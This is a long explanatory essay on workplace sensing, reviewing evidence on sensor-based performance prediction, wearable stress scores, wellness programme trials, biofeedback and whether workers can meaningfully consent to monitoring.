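In the 2019 paper, higher performers unlocked their phones less in the evening, had more deep sleep on survey days and had steadier heart rates during the week. Audia told the Tuck School of Business that such habits "require self-control", and that higher performers may have developed routines that help them succeed. This may be true, but the data fit other explanations just as well.

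Suppose Marek's father is seriously ill. Marek sleeps badly, checks his phone every evening for news from the hospital, and rates his work lower than usual. His phone use then correlates with poor performance, but his father's illness causes both. Taking away his phone would not improve his work and would make his evenings worse. Causation can also run from work to behavior, as when a bad day at the office keeps someone awake at night.

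Some of the differences may be flukes. With a 5% significance threshold, testing each of the 296 features once would pick out about 15 by chance even if none were related to performance. Mirjafari and colleagues required each feature to pass two tests, which reduces false findings, but the two tests overlap and the paper lists fewer than ten differences for the whole sample. Some of these are odd, and an employer that used them as a guide to good work would be rewarding broken sleep and weekend work. Higher performers spent longer awake during the night on weekdays, and higher performers who were not supervisors spent more time at work at weekends.

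The 2021 paper also calculated what would have to change for the model to predict a better day. For core tasks, those changes included six fewer phone unlocks and about 12 more minutes of low stress. Making these changes would alter the model's prediction but might not improve the person's work. Mirjafari and colleagues say that nobody has tested the suggestions in a trial. Testing them would mean giving the advice to a randomly chosen group of workers and comparing their performance with that of workers who didn't receive it.

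Lack of sleep can itself make people worse at their jobs, but the cause may be a new baby, an illness or a failing marriage. A manager can discuss a missed deadline with Marek without knowing when he went to bed. If the software shows her his sleep record, she learns about his private life whether or not his sleep affected the deadline. The case for monitoring sleep is stronger for a lorry driver, whose tiredness could kill somebody, but most of the people in Tesserae worked at desks.

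### The case for sensors over human judgement

The researchers mainly reply that the usual ratings are no better. Mirjafari and colleagues call them "manual, burdensome and potentially biased". The ratings are also infrequent. A manager who writes one appraisal a year may remember December much better than March, whereas a wristband records both. Audia argues that sensors can overcome the limitations of surveys by continuously recording what people do.

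This is a good argument against treating a manager's opinion as the truth, but it gives less support to the Tesserae models because they were trained on the same kind of rating. Adding ratings from colleagues and supervisors, as the researchers suggest, would show whether different people agree about who performs well, though those ratings depend on personal relationships. Sales figures and lines of code are less subjective, but they miss much of what makes somebody good at a job. It would be more convincing to train a model at some companies and test its predictions at others against several of these measures.

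The researchers were wary of using the technology to rank staff. Audia called the evaluation of individuals "the most delicate and controversial step" and thought it less problematic for companies to encourage workers to track themselves. Campbell said that any data shared beyond the employee should be team totals, seen only by a trusted supervisor. Mirjafari and colleagues think the whole model could run on the worker's phone, so the raw data would never have to leave it.

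Self-tracking also suits the models because they predicted better when they had a person's earlier ratings, and someone who uses the app privately has no reason to inflate those ratings. A wrong prediction would give her bad advice, whereas a wrong flag shown to her manager could lead to her dismissal.

### What office workers said they would accept

*Algorithmic Power or Punishment* (2023) reports interviews with information workers about software that uses passive sensing to infer their performance and well-being. Vedant Das Swain, who also worked on Tesserae, wrote it with five colleagues. The networking company Cisco paid for part of the research. Georgia Tech summarises the findings in *Examining the Boundaries of Using AI 'Sensing' to Understand Office Workers’ Performance* (2023).

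Monitoring work activity on work devices was appropriate in many cases, but work apps on personal devices were harder to accept. Webcams could also be a problem for people working at home, who might have to shut doors and blur the background to keep their private life out of view. Tesserae's equipment would therefore be difficult to introduce outside a research project, since it included an app on the worker's own phone and a beacon by the front door.

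Workers disagreed about whether to collect personal data. Some saw no reason for a machine to sense things they would not discuss with their supervisor. Others already knew what they did at work and wanted to see how their sleep and commuting affected it. A tool that lets each worker choose what to record and keeps the results private could satisfy both groups. It would be much harder to satisfy both with a single company-wide system, because the workers who want the sleep data want it for themselves.

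Participants felt strongly that they should see the software's prediction first, with enough time to change something or explain the circumstances. A father on paternity leave, for example, might have had to move a project deadline. Participants thought the result should go to somebody else who could help only later, if at all.

This would protect some of the 225 people wrongly flagged in the example above, but each would have to account for a wrong score, perhaps by revealing an illness or a family problem. Das Swain also sees a more basic difficulty, which is that employees have less power than their employers and that the gap will widen as employers collect more information about them.

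## Measuring stress with wearables: from the laboratory to the job

Garmin, which made the Tesserae wristband, promotes its stress tracking for research on employees and features a study in which 50 offshore wind workers wore its watches for 28 days. Stress has well-known effects on the heart and skin, but exercise, illness and excitement can have the same effects. In the field, the stress scores have agreed poorly with people's own reports of stress.

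### How a pulse becomes a stress score

Two branches of the nervous system regulate the heart. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for action by speeding up the heartbeat and making the skin sweat. The parasympathetic branch slows the heart at rest and keeps adjusting its timing, so the gaps between beats are uneven. Stress shifts the balance towards the sympathetic branch, which usually makes the heart beat faster and more regularly, so heart rate variability falls.

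The wristband's light sensor picks up each beat, and software measures the gaps between beats. One common measure of variability is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD:

RMSSD = √[Σ(Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)² / (n − 1)]

Here Rᵢ is the length of gap i and n is the number of gaps. Suppose four of Ana's gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. The differences are 50, −60 and 50, which gives an RMSSD of about 54 milliseconds. An hour later the gaps last 815, 825, 820 and 820 milliseconds, and the RMSSD is about 6. The average gap is 820 milliseconds both times, so her heart rate is 73 beats a minute both times. But software that relies on variability would rate her as more stressed the second time. Real scores use minutes of data instead of four gaps.

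This calculation needs precise timing, since an error of 20 milliseconds would obscure the second figure. Wristbands measure resting heart rate accurately, according to comparisons with chest straps cited in *The Use of Digitally Assessed Stress Levels to Model Change Processes*, but the gaps between beats are harder to measure. In *Toward Robust Stress Prediction in the Age of Wearables* (2022), Booth, Vrzakova and colleagues compared the Tesserae wristband with a chest strap that records the heart's electrical activity. The two devices' beat-to-beat measurements correlated at 0.70 to 0.79. Only 21 of the 136 volunteers who wore both had chest-strap data good enough for the comparison.

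Some devices also measure skin conductance. Sweat conducts electricity, so the skin's conductance rises when the sympathetic branch makes a person sweat. A motion sensor helps the software tell exertion from stress. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* explains that Garmin's software calculates a stress score from heart rate variability every three minutes but pauses during physical activity. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* reports that the score takes account of what is normal for each user. Scores run from 0 to 100, and Garmin labels those up to 25 as rest and those above 75 as high stress.

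Research models differ in how they combine these signals. A model might learn, for instance, to give more weight to a fast pulse when the wearer is sitting still and has slept badly.

### Other causes of the same signals

The motion sensor can detect Ana running to an emergency, but her heart may still be racing after she stops. Posture and the time of day can also affect the score, as can caffeine, according to nextpit's *Your Smartwatch Doesn't Know Much About Mental State*. Heat makes people sweat whether or not they are worried, which makes skin conductance especially hard to interpret in a hot kitchen or warehouse.

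Illness can also look like stress. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025), describe a study by Guan and colleagues in which people who had just been vaccinated had high heart rates and Garmin stress scores for some time, even if they reported no side effects. These readings reflected the body's reaction to the vaccine, which is not what a manager would understand by stress.

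Excitement is harder still to separate from stress, because both involve arousal and differ mainly in whether they are pleasant. Eiko Fried, a psychologist who worked on the 2025 study, told Leiden University (2025) that a faster heartbeat could mean that someone was afraid, excited or sexually aroused. His own watch once registered stress while he was happily catching up with people at a wedding. *Are you stressed or just excited?* compared Garmin scores with people's moods five times a day for 28 days. According to *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of research on college students, the scores were related to fairly intense positive moods but not to high-arousal negative ones. An employer using such scores could therefore mistake an enthusiastic team for an overworked one.

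Wearable stress readings would be easier to interpret if we knew what the wearer was doing. In *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights*, Brown, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked seven students to label events in their day and displayed the labels alongside the sensor data. Heart rate variability fell during mindfulness exercises, a change that a standard stress score would tend to register as stress. Seven people are too few to establish a general effect, but the labels let the students recognise a misleading reading. At work, however, employees would have to keep telling their employer what they were doing, so the sensing would no longer be passive.

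### Why the laboratory figures are so high

In a laboratory, researchers know what is happening because they have arranged it. In a 2017 study, Martinez Mozos and colleagues combined the sociometric badge with a sensor worn on the wrist and fingers, and put 18 student volunteers through the Trier Social Stress Test. Each participant first answered easy questions for two minutes, such as how they had got there. They then prepared for a mock job interview for three minutes and presented themselves to a live audience and a video camera for five. Next they counted backwards from 1,022 in steps of 13 for five minutes, starting again after every mistake. The session ended with more easy questions.

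The researchers labelled the interview and the counting as stressful and the easy questions as neutral, and trained a separate model for each participant. The models classified 94% of the test measurements correctly. They misclassified 9% of the neutral measurements and about 4% of the stressful ones. Labelling every measurement as stressful would have been correct 62% of the time, because the stressful tasks took up most of the session.

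The 94% is still too high an estimate of how accurate the system would be on another day. The sensors supplied ten measurements a second, and the researchers randomly put three-quarters of them into the training data. Most test measurements would therefore have a near-identical one in the training data, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. The model was tested only on other moments from the same 23-minute session.

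The model may also have detected the tasks instead of the stress. The badge, which recorded voice and movement, reached 89% alone, whereas the pulse and skin sensors reached 79%. Martinez Mozos and colleagues suggest that the badge did better because the test required people to talk continuously and let them move about. A model that has learned to associate continuous talking with stress would be useless for a teacher or a salesperson. In questionnaires, participants reported more anxiety after the session than before it, but the researchers did not ask them how they felt during each task.

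Accuracy tends to fall when the same technology is used outside the laboratory. *Stress* (2015) describes cStress, an algorithm that used heart and breathing data from a chest band. In the laboratory, it detected 88.6% of stress and gave false alarms 4.7% of the time. In a week of ordinary life, its accuracy was 72%. The laboratory figures measure different things from the 72%, so the exact size of the drop is unclear.

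Stress in daily life may not affect the body in the expected direction. In *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors*, physiological arousal fell, on average, during the week the researchers designated as stressful. When participants reported more social stress, their average heart rate was slightly lower. Skin conductance responses did rise with some kinds of stress, but the relationships were weak.

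### A year of data from office workers

Booth and colleagues provide a much tougher test at work. They used data from 606 Tesserae participants. On each of the first 56 days, participants received a text message at 8 a.m., noon or 4 p.m. asking them to rate their current stress from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 597 people who answered at least seven times, who gave 28,226 ratings in total. They calculated 488 features from the wristband, phone, Bluetooth beacons and weather records, and tested every model on people whose data they had not used to train it.

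The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its ranking of each person's days from least to most stressful had an average correlation of 0.19 with that person's own ratings, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the rankings. This was clearly better than chance, and adding one anxiety questionnaire from the start of the study raised the correlation to 0.25. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.00 for Garmin's stress score and 0.01 for heart rate variability alone.

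Even the 0.19 came partly from information an employer already has. The most important feature by far was whether the person had gone to work that day, and humidity and the times of sunrise and sunset also ranked highly. The model also could not identify the most stressful days. Fewer than 5% of ratings were above 3, so it had few examples of severe stress to learn from, and its predictions stayed close to the middle.

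Other studies report accuracies of 80% or 90% even though the underlying relationships are weak. Booth and colleagues found that many of these studies had made the problem easier. Some tested models on people who were also in the training data, which also inflated the Tesserae performance results. Others discarded mid-range stress ratings and compared only the most and least stressed people. An employer could not do this, because most of its employees are in the middle.

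Reducing a stress scale to two categories can be just as misleading. To compare their results with earlier work, Booth and colleagues divided each person's ratings into high and low and trained new models. The best had an F1 score of 0.75, close to the 0.77 that Mishra and colleagues had reported in another field study. But its accuracy was only 62%, with a precision of 65% and a recall of 89%. These figures imply that roughly 64% of the ratings belonged to the target category. Putting every rating in that category would have given an accuracy of about 64% and an F1 score of about 0.78, so a respectable-looking F1 score can come from a model with no useful skill.

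Models fitted to one person usually predict stress better. *AdaptStress* (2026) cites a study that recorded the phone movements of about 30 people at work for eight weeks. Models trained on a person's own data predicted their reported stress with 71% accuracy, compared with 60% for models trained on data from similar people. But personal models of stress, like those of job performance, need weeks of ratings first.

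### Commercial scores against people's own reports

Siepe and colleagues tested a newer Garmin watch on students in the Netherlands. For 85 days, the students received four short surveys a day that included the statement "I feel stressed right now", which they rated from 1 to 7. The stress analysis covered 730 people. The researchers compared each answer with the watch's average stress score in the surrounding half-hour and checked whether a person's score rose when they felt more stressed than usual.

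The watch's stress score barely rose with the stress people reported. An extra point of reported stress went with an extra 0.49 points on the watch's 100-point scale. Going from the lowest possible answer to the highest would raise the expected score by only about three points, whereas evening scores were about 23 points higher than morning ones. The standardised association was 0.026, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It also varied between people, and for a substantial number it was negative, meaning that the watch tended to show less stress when they felt more.

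The researchers repeated the analysis with periods from 15 minutes to four hours, before, around and after each survey. The relationship changed slightly but stayed very small. Fried called the correlation "basically zero" in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren't That Good at Measuring Stress*. The result is unlikely to be peculiar to students, though they may experience different kinds of stress from employees, because Booth and colleagues had already found no relationship among working adults with an earlier Garmin model.

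*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) is somewhat more favourable, concluding that both heart rate and the Garmin score give some indication of mental stress. Heart rate had the strongest relationship with reported stress, while the Garmin score was only marginally useful for predicting it. If heart rate works better than a score calculated with an undisclosed formula, employers have little reason to pay for the score.

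Garmin advises people to wear the device as much as possible, especially during sleep, so that the software can learn their full range. This might help a little, since for the typical student in the Siepe study, the watch had no usable stress score for 42% of the surveys. But the sleep time recorded by the same watches had a standardised association of 0.26 with how well students said they had slept, ten times the figure for stress. Missing data and careless answers are therefore unlikely to fully explain the weak association for stress.

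### The semantic gap

Sensor readings and questionnaire answers may differ because they measure different things. Siepe and colleagues take this argument from a 2022 paper by Vedant Das Swain and colleagues, who called the difference a "semantic gap". "Stress" can mean a state of the body, such as a fast and regular heartbeat, or a person's judgement that they are under strain. Ana might have a pounding heart during an emergency but feel in control, then sit quietly that evening dreading a meeting with her manager. The wristband would record more stress during the emergency, but she would report more before the meeting.

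If this is right, a better sensor cannot solve the problem, because it would measure Ana's heartbeat more precisely but still not show what she dreads.

Poor measurement is the main rival explanation. Siepe and colleagues used a single question about stress, and the average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, which left little variation to detect. About 57% of the watch's scores were 25 or lower, and suspiciously many were exactly 25, the highest score that counts as rest. The researchers speculate that Garmin may have designed the scores this way to avoid telling users too often that they are stressed. That would make the scores less informative.

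Both explanations are probably partly true. Careless answers can't easily explain the vaccination result, since an immune response can plausibly raise the score of someone who feels fine. Even in laboratories with better equipment, people's reported stress and their bodily reactions sometimes overlap very little. *Measuring affective state* also fits the idea of a semantic gap. Its personal models predicted how aroused people felt (an average correlation of 0.36) a little better than how pleasant they felt (0.28). But the gap is only partial, since Booth and colleagues could predict some of the variation in reported stress.

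Nepal and colleagues review one study that used cortisol in saliva, rather than a questionnaire, as ground truth and classified construction workers' stress as low, medium or high with about 73% accuracy. Another study used self-reports from hospital staff and reached only 58% accuracy with two categories, even though two are easier to tell apart than three. We would expect this difference if sensors track the body better than they track feelings, but the first study had only ten workers, and the two studies differed in many other ways.

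Defenders of wearables can argue that a sensor might be useful precisely because it disagrees with a questionnaire, if the body shows strain that a worker hasn't noticed or won't admit. Siepe and colleagues likewise do not think their result makes the watch's score useless, because it may add information that self-reports lack. To support this defence, researchers would have to show that the score predicts something that matters, such as later sickness absence, better than a questionnaire does alone. *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data*, a feasibility study, takes a similar approach, using daily Garmin stress scores as one of several inputs for identifying burnout.

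An employer that wants to know whether night-shift workers feel overworked can ask them, ideally anonymously. A sensor is better suited to detecting physical strain, such as a dangerously high heart rate in hot conditions, and the employer should then describe what it measures as physical strain.

### Unequal errors

A stress score may also be less accurate for some groups of workers than for others. Skin tone is one concern, because melanin absorbs some of the light that optical sensors rely on. Booth and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bent and colleagues as evidence that optical heart measurements are robust to differences in skin colour. However, one study cannot establish this for every device, and a stress score can be wrong even when the pulse reading is accurate.

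Optical measurements get worse as people move more, which affects comparisons between jobs. A hospital porter moves for most of a shift, so the porter's stress estimates are based on fewer and less typical moments than a receptionist's.

The evidence on age and sex is mixed. Booth and colleagues found that age, sex, education and income did not predict how accurate their model was for a given person. Siepe and colleagues found no effect of age or gender on the relationship between the watch's score and reported stress, though their participants averaged only 22.5 years old. By contrast, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* found that the body's response to mental stress varied with sex and resting heart rate variability.

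The null results are weaker evidence than they look, because a score that hardly tracks anybody's stress has little room to track one group's stress better than another's. Equal correlations also do not guarantee equal treatment. If one group's scores are ten points higher every day, the within-person correlations can be the same in both groups, but a fixed cut-off will flag the higher-scoring group more often. Adjusting the score to each person's normal range, as Garmin does, should reduce this.

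Personal adjustment works less well when a person's normal range changes. Pregnancy raises the resting heart rate over several months, so a baseline from before the pregnancy would make an ordinary day look stressful. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the heart and dampen its response to stress, so the software might miss stress in people who take them. A tremor, or pushing a wheelchair, could register as exercise and stop the software from producing a score.

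The main accuracy figures are of little use for workers with heart or mental health conditions. Martinez Mozos and colleagues excluded people with heart or anxiety disorders. Siepe and colleagues excluded students with moderate to high levels of depression and those receiving treatment for it. Both teams had good reasons, including participants' welfare, but a company-wide scheme would include many people like those they excluded.

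Unequal false alarm rates can mislead a manager even when the software detects stress equally well in every group. Imagine two groups of 1,000 workers, each with 200 who are severely stressed. The software flags 70% of those 200, or 140 people, in each group. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other workers in group A and 20% in group B, perhaps because more people in group B have a condition that raises the heart rate.

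| | Group A | Group B | Group B, stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Stressed people flagged | 140 | 140 | 107 |
| Other people flagged | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Total flags | 220 | 300 | 187 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 47% | 57% |

The two groups are equally stressed, but an unstressed person in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A. A manager who counted the flags would conclude that group B was under more stress. If flags lead to lighter duties or fewer promotions, unstressed people in group B will face these consequences more often than those in group A.

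The last column shows what happens if the employer raises the cut-off for group B until the false alarm rates match. The calculation assumes that the scores of stressed and unstressed people follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example about job performance. The software then finds only 107 of the 200 stressed people in group B, 33 fewer than before. The employer would also have to know who belongs in which group, which could mean asking workers whether they are pregnant or what medicines they take.

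## Wellness wearables: do they help, and can workers refuse?

A stress score too unreliable for judging Ana might still help her if seeing it made her go to bed earlier. Some employers offer wearables for this reason, often within a wellness programme that also includes health checks, exercise classes and cash rewards. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) puts the number of US workers covered by wellness programmes at over 50 million.

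Monitoring meant to benefit workers can be harder to refuse than other monitoring. A worker can object to a camera on privacy grounds, but she may seem ungrateful if she objects to a free health tracker, even though the tracker collects more intimate data.

### What the large trials of wellness programmes found

The two biggest US trials tested programmes of health advice, classes and check-ups, so they can't tell us whether a wristband works by itself. However, they show how easily an ineffective wellness scheme can appear to work.

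*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) reports a randomised trial at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American chain of warehouse stores. The researchers randomly chose 20 sites with 4,037 employees to receive the programme and compared them with 140 sites with 28,937 employees. Dietitians ran eight modules on subjects such as nutrition, exercise and stress. Employees typically received a $25 gift card for completing a module, according to *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

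After 18 months, two of the 80 outcomes had improved. At the sites with the programme, 70% of employees said they exercised regularly, compared with 62% elsewhere, and 69% said they were managing their weight, compared with 55%. Both differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But the programme had no significant effect on body mass index, blood pressure, cholesterol, medical spending, absence or job performance. Either the extra exercise was too little to affect these measures, or the programme mainly changed how people answered questions about exercise.

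The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that eighteen months may also have been too short, and cited an editorial suggesting that employers target workers at higher risk. Song and Baicker later published three-year results comparing 25 sites that had received the programme with 135 that had not. They still found no significant difference in health, medical spending or staff retention, according to MedCity News.

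Jones and colleagues ran the other trial at the University of Illinois. They invited 12,459 employees, and 4,834 enrolled. They randomly offered 3,300 of these a two-year programme called iThrive, which the other 1,534 could not join. The programme included an annual health check, an online questionnaire about health habits, and classes such as tai chi and weight management. Employees could take part in paid time and earn between $50 and $650 for completing everything.

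In the first year, the researchers found no significant effect on 40 of 42 outcomes, including every measure of medical spending, productivity and health behaviour. The two exceptions were that more people in the programme group reported a health screening and more thought that management made health and safety a priority, but the second difference disappeared after the first year. The lack of effect on the main outcomes persisted for up to 30 months. Reif, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs*, examined clinical measurements from the Illinois trial and found no significant effect after two years. However, 92% of the programme group had a primary care doctor, compared with 86% of the control group.

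Small trials can miss real effects, but this one was large enough that its confidence intervals for medical spending and absence excluded 84% of the effects reported in 112 previous studies.

Jones and colleagues also showed why earlier studies may have been too favourable. In the year before iThrive began, the people who later joined had medical costs $1,384 lower than those who did not. An employer that compared the two groups afterwards could have credited the programme with a difference that already existed. When the researchers made this comparison, they got a result similar to those of earlier non-randomised studies, but their randomised data ruled that result out. A wearables company has the same problem if it compares people who wear its device with people who don't.

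Defenders of wellness programmes can reasonably object that many employees hardly took part. At BJ's, employees completed an average of 1.3 modules. In Illinois, 1,900 of the 3,300 people offered iThrive attended the first health check, and only 342 took part in an activity in the final term. However, an ordinary employer would also have trouble keeping people interested, and when Jones and colleagues estimated the effect on those who did participate, the results for medical spending were no more encouraging.

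### Trials of trackers and smartwatches

*Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the Fitbit Zip, a step counter worn at the waist, among 800 full-time employees from 13 organisations in Singapore. The researchers randomly divided the employees into four groups. One group received no tracker, and another received only the Fitbit. The other two received the Fitbit and, for six months, a weekly reward of S$15 for at least 50,000 steps or S$30 for at least 70,000. One of these groups kept the money, and the other gave it to charity.

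The researchers measured exercise with a separate, sealed device, so nobody could improve their result just by wearing the Fitbit more. They counted minutes of moderate or vigorous activity in bouts of at least ten minutes. The table shows how many more of these minutes each group did per week than the group without trackers.

| Group | At 6 months, when rewards ended | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|
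| Fitbit only | 16 minutes (not significant) | 37 minutes |
| Fitbit and charity reward | 21 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Fitbit and cash reward | 29 minutes | 15 minutes (not significant) |

Cash payments had the largest effect while they lasted, but six months after they stopped, the people who had received them were exercising 23 minutes a week less than those who had only been given a Fitbit. Payment may have replaced some people's own reasons for walking, so an employer that starts paying for steps may have to keep paying. None of the groups improved in weight, blood pressure or any other health outcome at either point.

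The Fitbit's 37-minute advantage exceeds the 30 minutes that the researchers considered the minimum likely to improve health. But it arose because the people without trackers had become less active, so the Fitbit seems to have slowed a decline rather than increased activity. According to the journal's press release, which Shannon (2016) reposted as *Even with charity or cash incentives, activity trackers do not appear to improve health*, 90% of participants stopped using the devices once the incentives ended, so it is unclear how the trackers could keep affecting activity after that.

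Dyrbye, West and colleagues (2025) looked at well-being in a more recent trial, *Smartwatch Use and Physician Well-Being*. They gave Garmin smartwatches to 92 physicians at two American medical centres and made another 92 wait six months for theirs. The physicians could see their own heart rate, sleep, activity and stress readings.

After six months, 41% of the physicians with watches met the definition of burnout, compared with 51% of those still waiting for one. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size. But the watch group had started with more burnout, at 50% compared with 43%. After adjusting for this and other differences, such as working hours, the researchers estimated that the watch reduced the odds of burnout by 54%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 1% reduction to a 79% reduction, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing.

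A 54% reduction in the odds of burnout is also smaller than a 54% reduction in the share of people burnt out. If half of a group would otherwise be burnt out, the odds are 1 to 1. Reducing the odds by 54% makes them 0.46 to 1, which means about 32% of the group (0.46 ÷ 1.46) would still be burnt out.

The physicians with watches also scored higher on resilience, the ability to cope with difficulty. Their adjusted advantage was 2.7 points on a 40-point scale after three months but only 1.2 points after six, a small effect of 0.17 standard deviations. The watches had no significant effect on stress, sleepiness, depressive symptoms or quality of life. The six-month results for burnout (p = 0.046) and resilience (p = 0.03) would not be significant after a common correction for testing six outcomes, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

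Everybody knew who had a watch, and the watch group also received newsletters and technical support. Dyrbye and colleagues argue that if people had felt better only because they expected to, they should have improved on all the measures. That is a fair argument that expectation wasn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out chance.

At six months, 85 of the 92 physicians with watches and 91 of the 92 without answered the survey, and the watch group had worn the device about 76% of the time. Scores continued to improve over the next six months, but by then both groups had watches, so there was no longer a comparison group. The participants were volunteers, most of them young and white, and all worked at academic hospitals. Warehouse staff whose employer already tracks their speed might welcome a watch less.

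### Does stress feedback help?

Biofeedback goes further than a watch by training people to change what the sensor measures. In heart rate variability biofeedback, the wearer breathes slowly while a screen shows how her heart responds, and she adjusts her breathing to increase the variation.

*Efficacy and Methodology of Remote Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Interventions* (2025) pools 18 studies of 1,352 people, not all of them workers, who did biofeedback outside a clinic. Biofeedback reduced symptoms of depression and raised heart rate variability, but did not significantly change how stressed people felt. This is a further sign that stress sensors and stress questionnaires measure different things. People doing biofeedback were also about a third more likely to drop out than people in the comparison groups, so the method is less convenient than it looks in a short app demonstration.

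Results from individual studies can look better than they are. *Feasibility and Effectiveness of Portable/Remote Heart Rate Variability (HRV) Biofeedback Training* (2025) reports a trial in which the biofeedback group's stress fell by about a third of a standard deviation by the end of training and by about two-thirds at a later follow-up. But the trial found no significant differences between this group and two others, one doing exercise and the other mindfulness meditation. All three activities may have helped, or stressed volunteers may tend to improve anyway. The trial therefore gives employers no reason to buy sensors instead of offering time for exercise.

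The evidence from health care is somewhat better. *Enhancing wellness* (2026), a review of biofeedback for health professionals, includes Hsieh's study of 135 psychiatric nurses in Taiwan who had experienced violence at work. After six weeks, nurses who had trained with biofeedback, either in weekly hour-long sessions or through a smartphone programme, had improved more on depressive symptoms and resilience than nurses who received neither. Work stress fell significantly only in the smartphone group. Neither form of training would have reduced violence on the wards, and because the nurses came from only three hospitals, a change at one of them during the six weeks could have affected the results.

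### Who needs to see the data?

These trials tested the effects of giving people feedback about themselves. Researchers also collected some of the data, but no trial tested whether workers benefit when their employer sees it. The trials therefore give modest support to private feedback but no direct support to showing managers the data, whether as group averages or by name. A trial could test group reports by giving workers at every site the same watch and sending averages to managers at a randomly chosen half of the sites.

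People's expectations of each arrangement are clearer. For *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* (2023), Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues interviewed 33 people in 2022: 11 in roles such as human resources, law or company leadership, 11 who built AI systems, and 11 workers whom the technology would monitor. The researchers showed them four storyboards about apps that sensed working hours, distraction by e-mail, emotions and suitability for a job. Every story ended well, which may have made the apps look better, but the researchers also offered a list of possible harms to anyone who couldn't think of any. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each opinion is.

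Interviewees thought group data could reveal problems that no individual can fix. If a whole team is working late, for example, its manager could use the figures to argue for hiring another person. But one participant worried that employers could draw unfair conclusions from averages. If period pain made some women less productive on some days, an employer might see lower figures for women and conclude that they cared less about their jobs.

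Reports on named workers could help those who find it hard to ask for support. One woman said that raising such problems with a manager was shameful in her culture, and that an app that brought up her long hours would make the conversation easier. The same information could also hurt workers, even if the manager meant well. Another worker said that a manager who knew someone was busy might withhold a new project that person badly wanted.

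Resident physicians, who are still in training, have particular reason to worry about what their supervisors see. In *Burnout and the Quantified Workplace* (2022), Adler and colleagues showed residents and supervising physicians mock-ups of a dashboard with residents' sleep, activity and working time. Kawakami and colleagues write that the study revealed tensions between measuring well-being better and changing what information passes from worker to workplace. A resident's sleep data might help to prove that the rota is too demanding, but the hospital sets the rota and could shorten it without the data.

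### What meaningful consent requires

Most apps ask for consent once, with a page of terms and a button. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) apply a stricter standard called FRIES, a set of five conditions that Planned Parenthood, an American sexual health organisation, developed for sexual consent. They discussed the conditions with 15 people in six focus groups, one of which had only one participant. Participants imagined that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work device and a wearable, and that managers encouraged them to use it but did not require it.

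| Condition | Meaning | Problem that participants described |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The person is under no pressure | Workers may fear disappointing a manager or losing their job |
| Reversible | The person can withdraw at any time | After sign-up, it is hard to find and change the terms |
| Informed | The person understands what they are agreeing to | Workers may not know who sees the data or how the software interprets them |
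| Enthusiastic | The person actively wants to take part | People often accept data collection as the price of a useful service |
| Specific | Agreement to one use does not cover others | Refusing one kind of data can mean losing the whole app |

Better design can solve some of these problems. Amellio could ask for separate consent to collect sleep and location data, remind people every few months what they agreed to, and delete their data when they leave the company. But asking more often could lead people to click "yes" without reading, which one participant thought had happened with cookie notices on websites.

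Pressure from an employer is much harder to remove through design. The researchers suggested that workers could discuss their concerns with their manager and one of Amellio's developers. A participant with experience of union organising said this would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another did not want to reveal that he was autistic to explain why the app might misread him. Participants preferred group conversations, or a mentor with no authority over them. They also wanted a guarantee that no one would be penalised for refusing. One argued that managers should not know who had signed up, since managers can otherwise learn something about a worker from a refusal, as with the sociometric badge.

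Participants disagreed about whether a manager's encouragement was coercive. One thought an offer to all staff would be fine, but singling out an individual would not. Some also thought requiring enthusiasm was too strict, since people routinely use services without being enthusiastic about sharing their data. That is a fair point, but leaving a job is harder than leaving a social media site.

The study is too small and its participants too unusual to show what workers in general think. All were white or Asian and highly educated, and most worked in technology. They had more knowledge and probably more bargaining power than most workers, so the difficulties they described may well be worse for a cleaner or a warehouse picker. Both this study and the one by Kawakami and colleagues concerned imaginary apps, and both teams included researchers from Microsoft, which sells workplace software.

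### When refusing costs money

The agency that insures West Virginia's public employees planned to introduce Go365, an app from the insurer Humana that awards points for activities such as walking and having health checks. Members who refused to take part, or earned too few points, would pay an extra $25 a month for insurance, and their annual deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance contributes, would rise by $500. Teachers went on strike in February 2018 over pay and insurance costs, and the app was among their grievances. The state dropped the penalties.

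Refusing would have cost a healthy member who seldom saw a doctor $300 a year in monthly charges. A member who needed enough medical care to use up the higher deductible would have lost $800, so privacy would have cost more for people who were ill.

It would also have taken a larger share of income from low-paid workers. J-PAL reports that full-time hourly staff at BJ's earned about $25,000 a year on average and part-timers about $10,000. A $300 charge would take 1.2% of the full-timer's pay and 3% of the part-timer's, but 0.3% of a $100,000 salary. A part-time shelf stacker might therefore feel she had no choice about using the app, even if a manager on that salary regarded it as optional.

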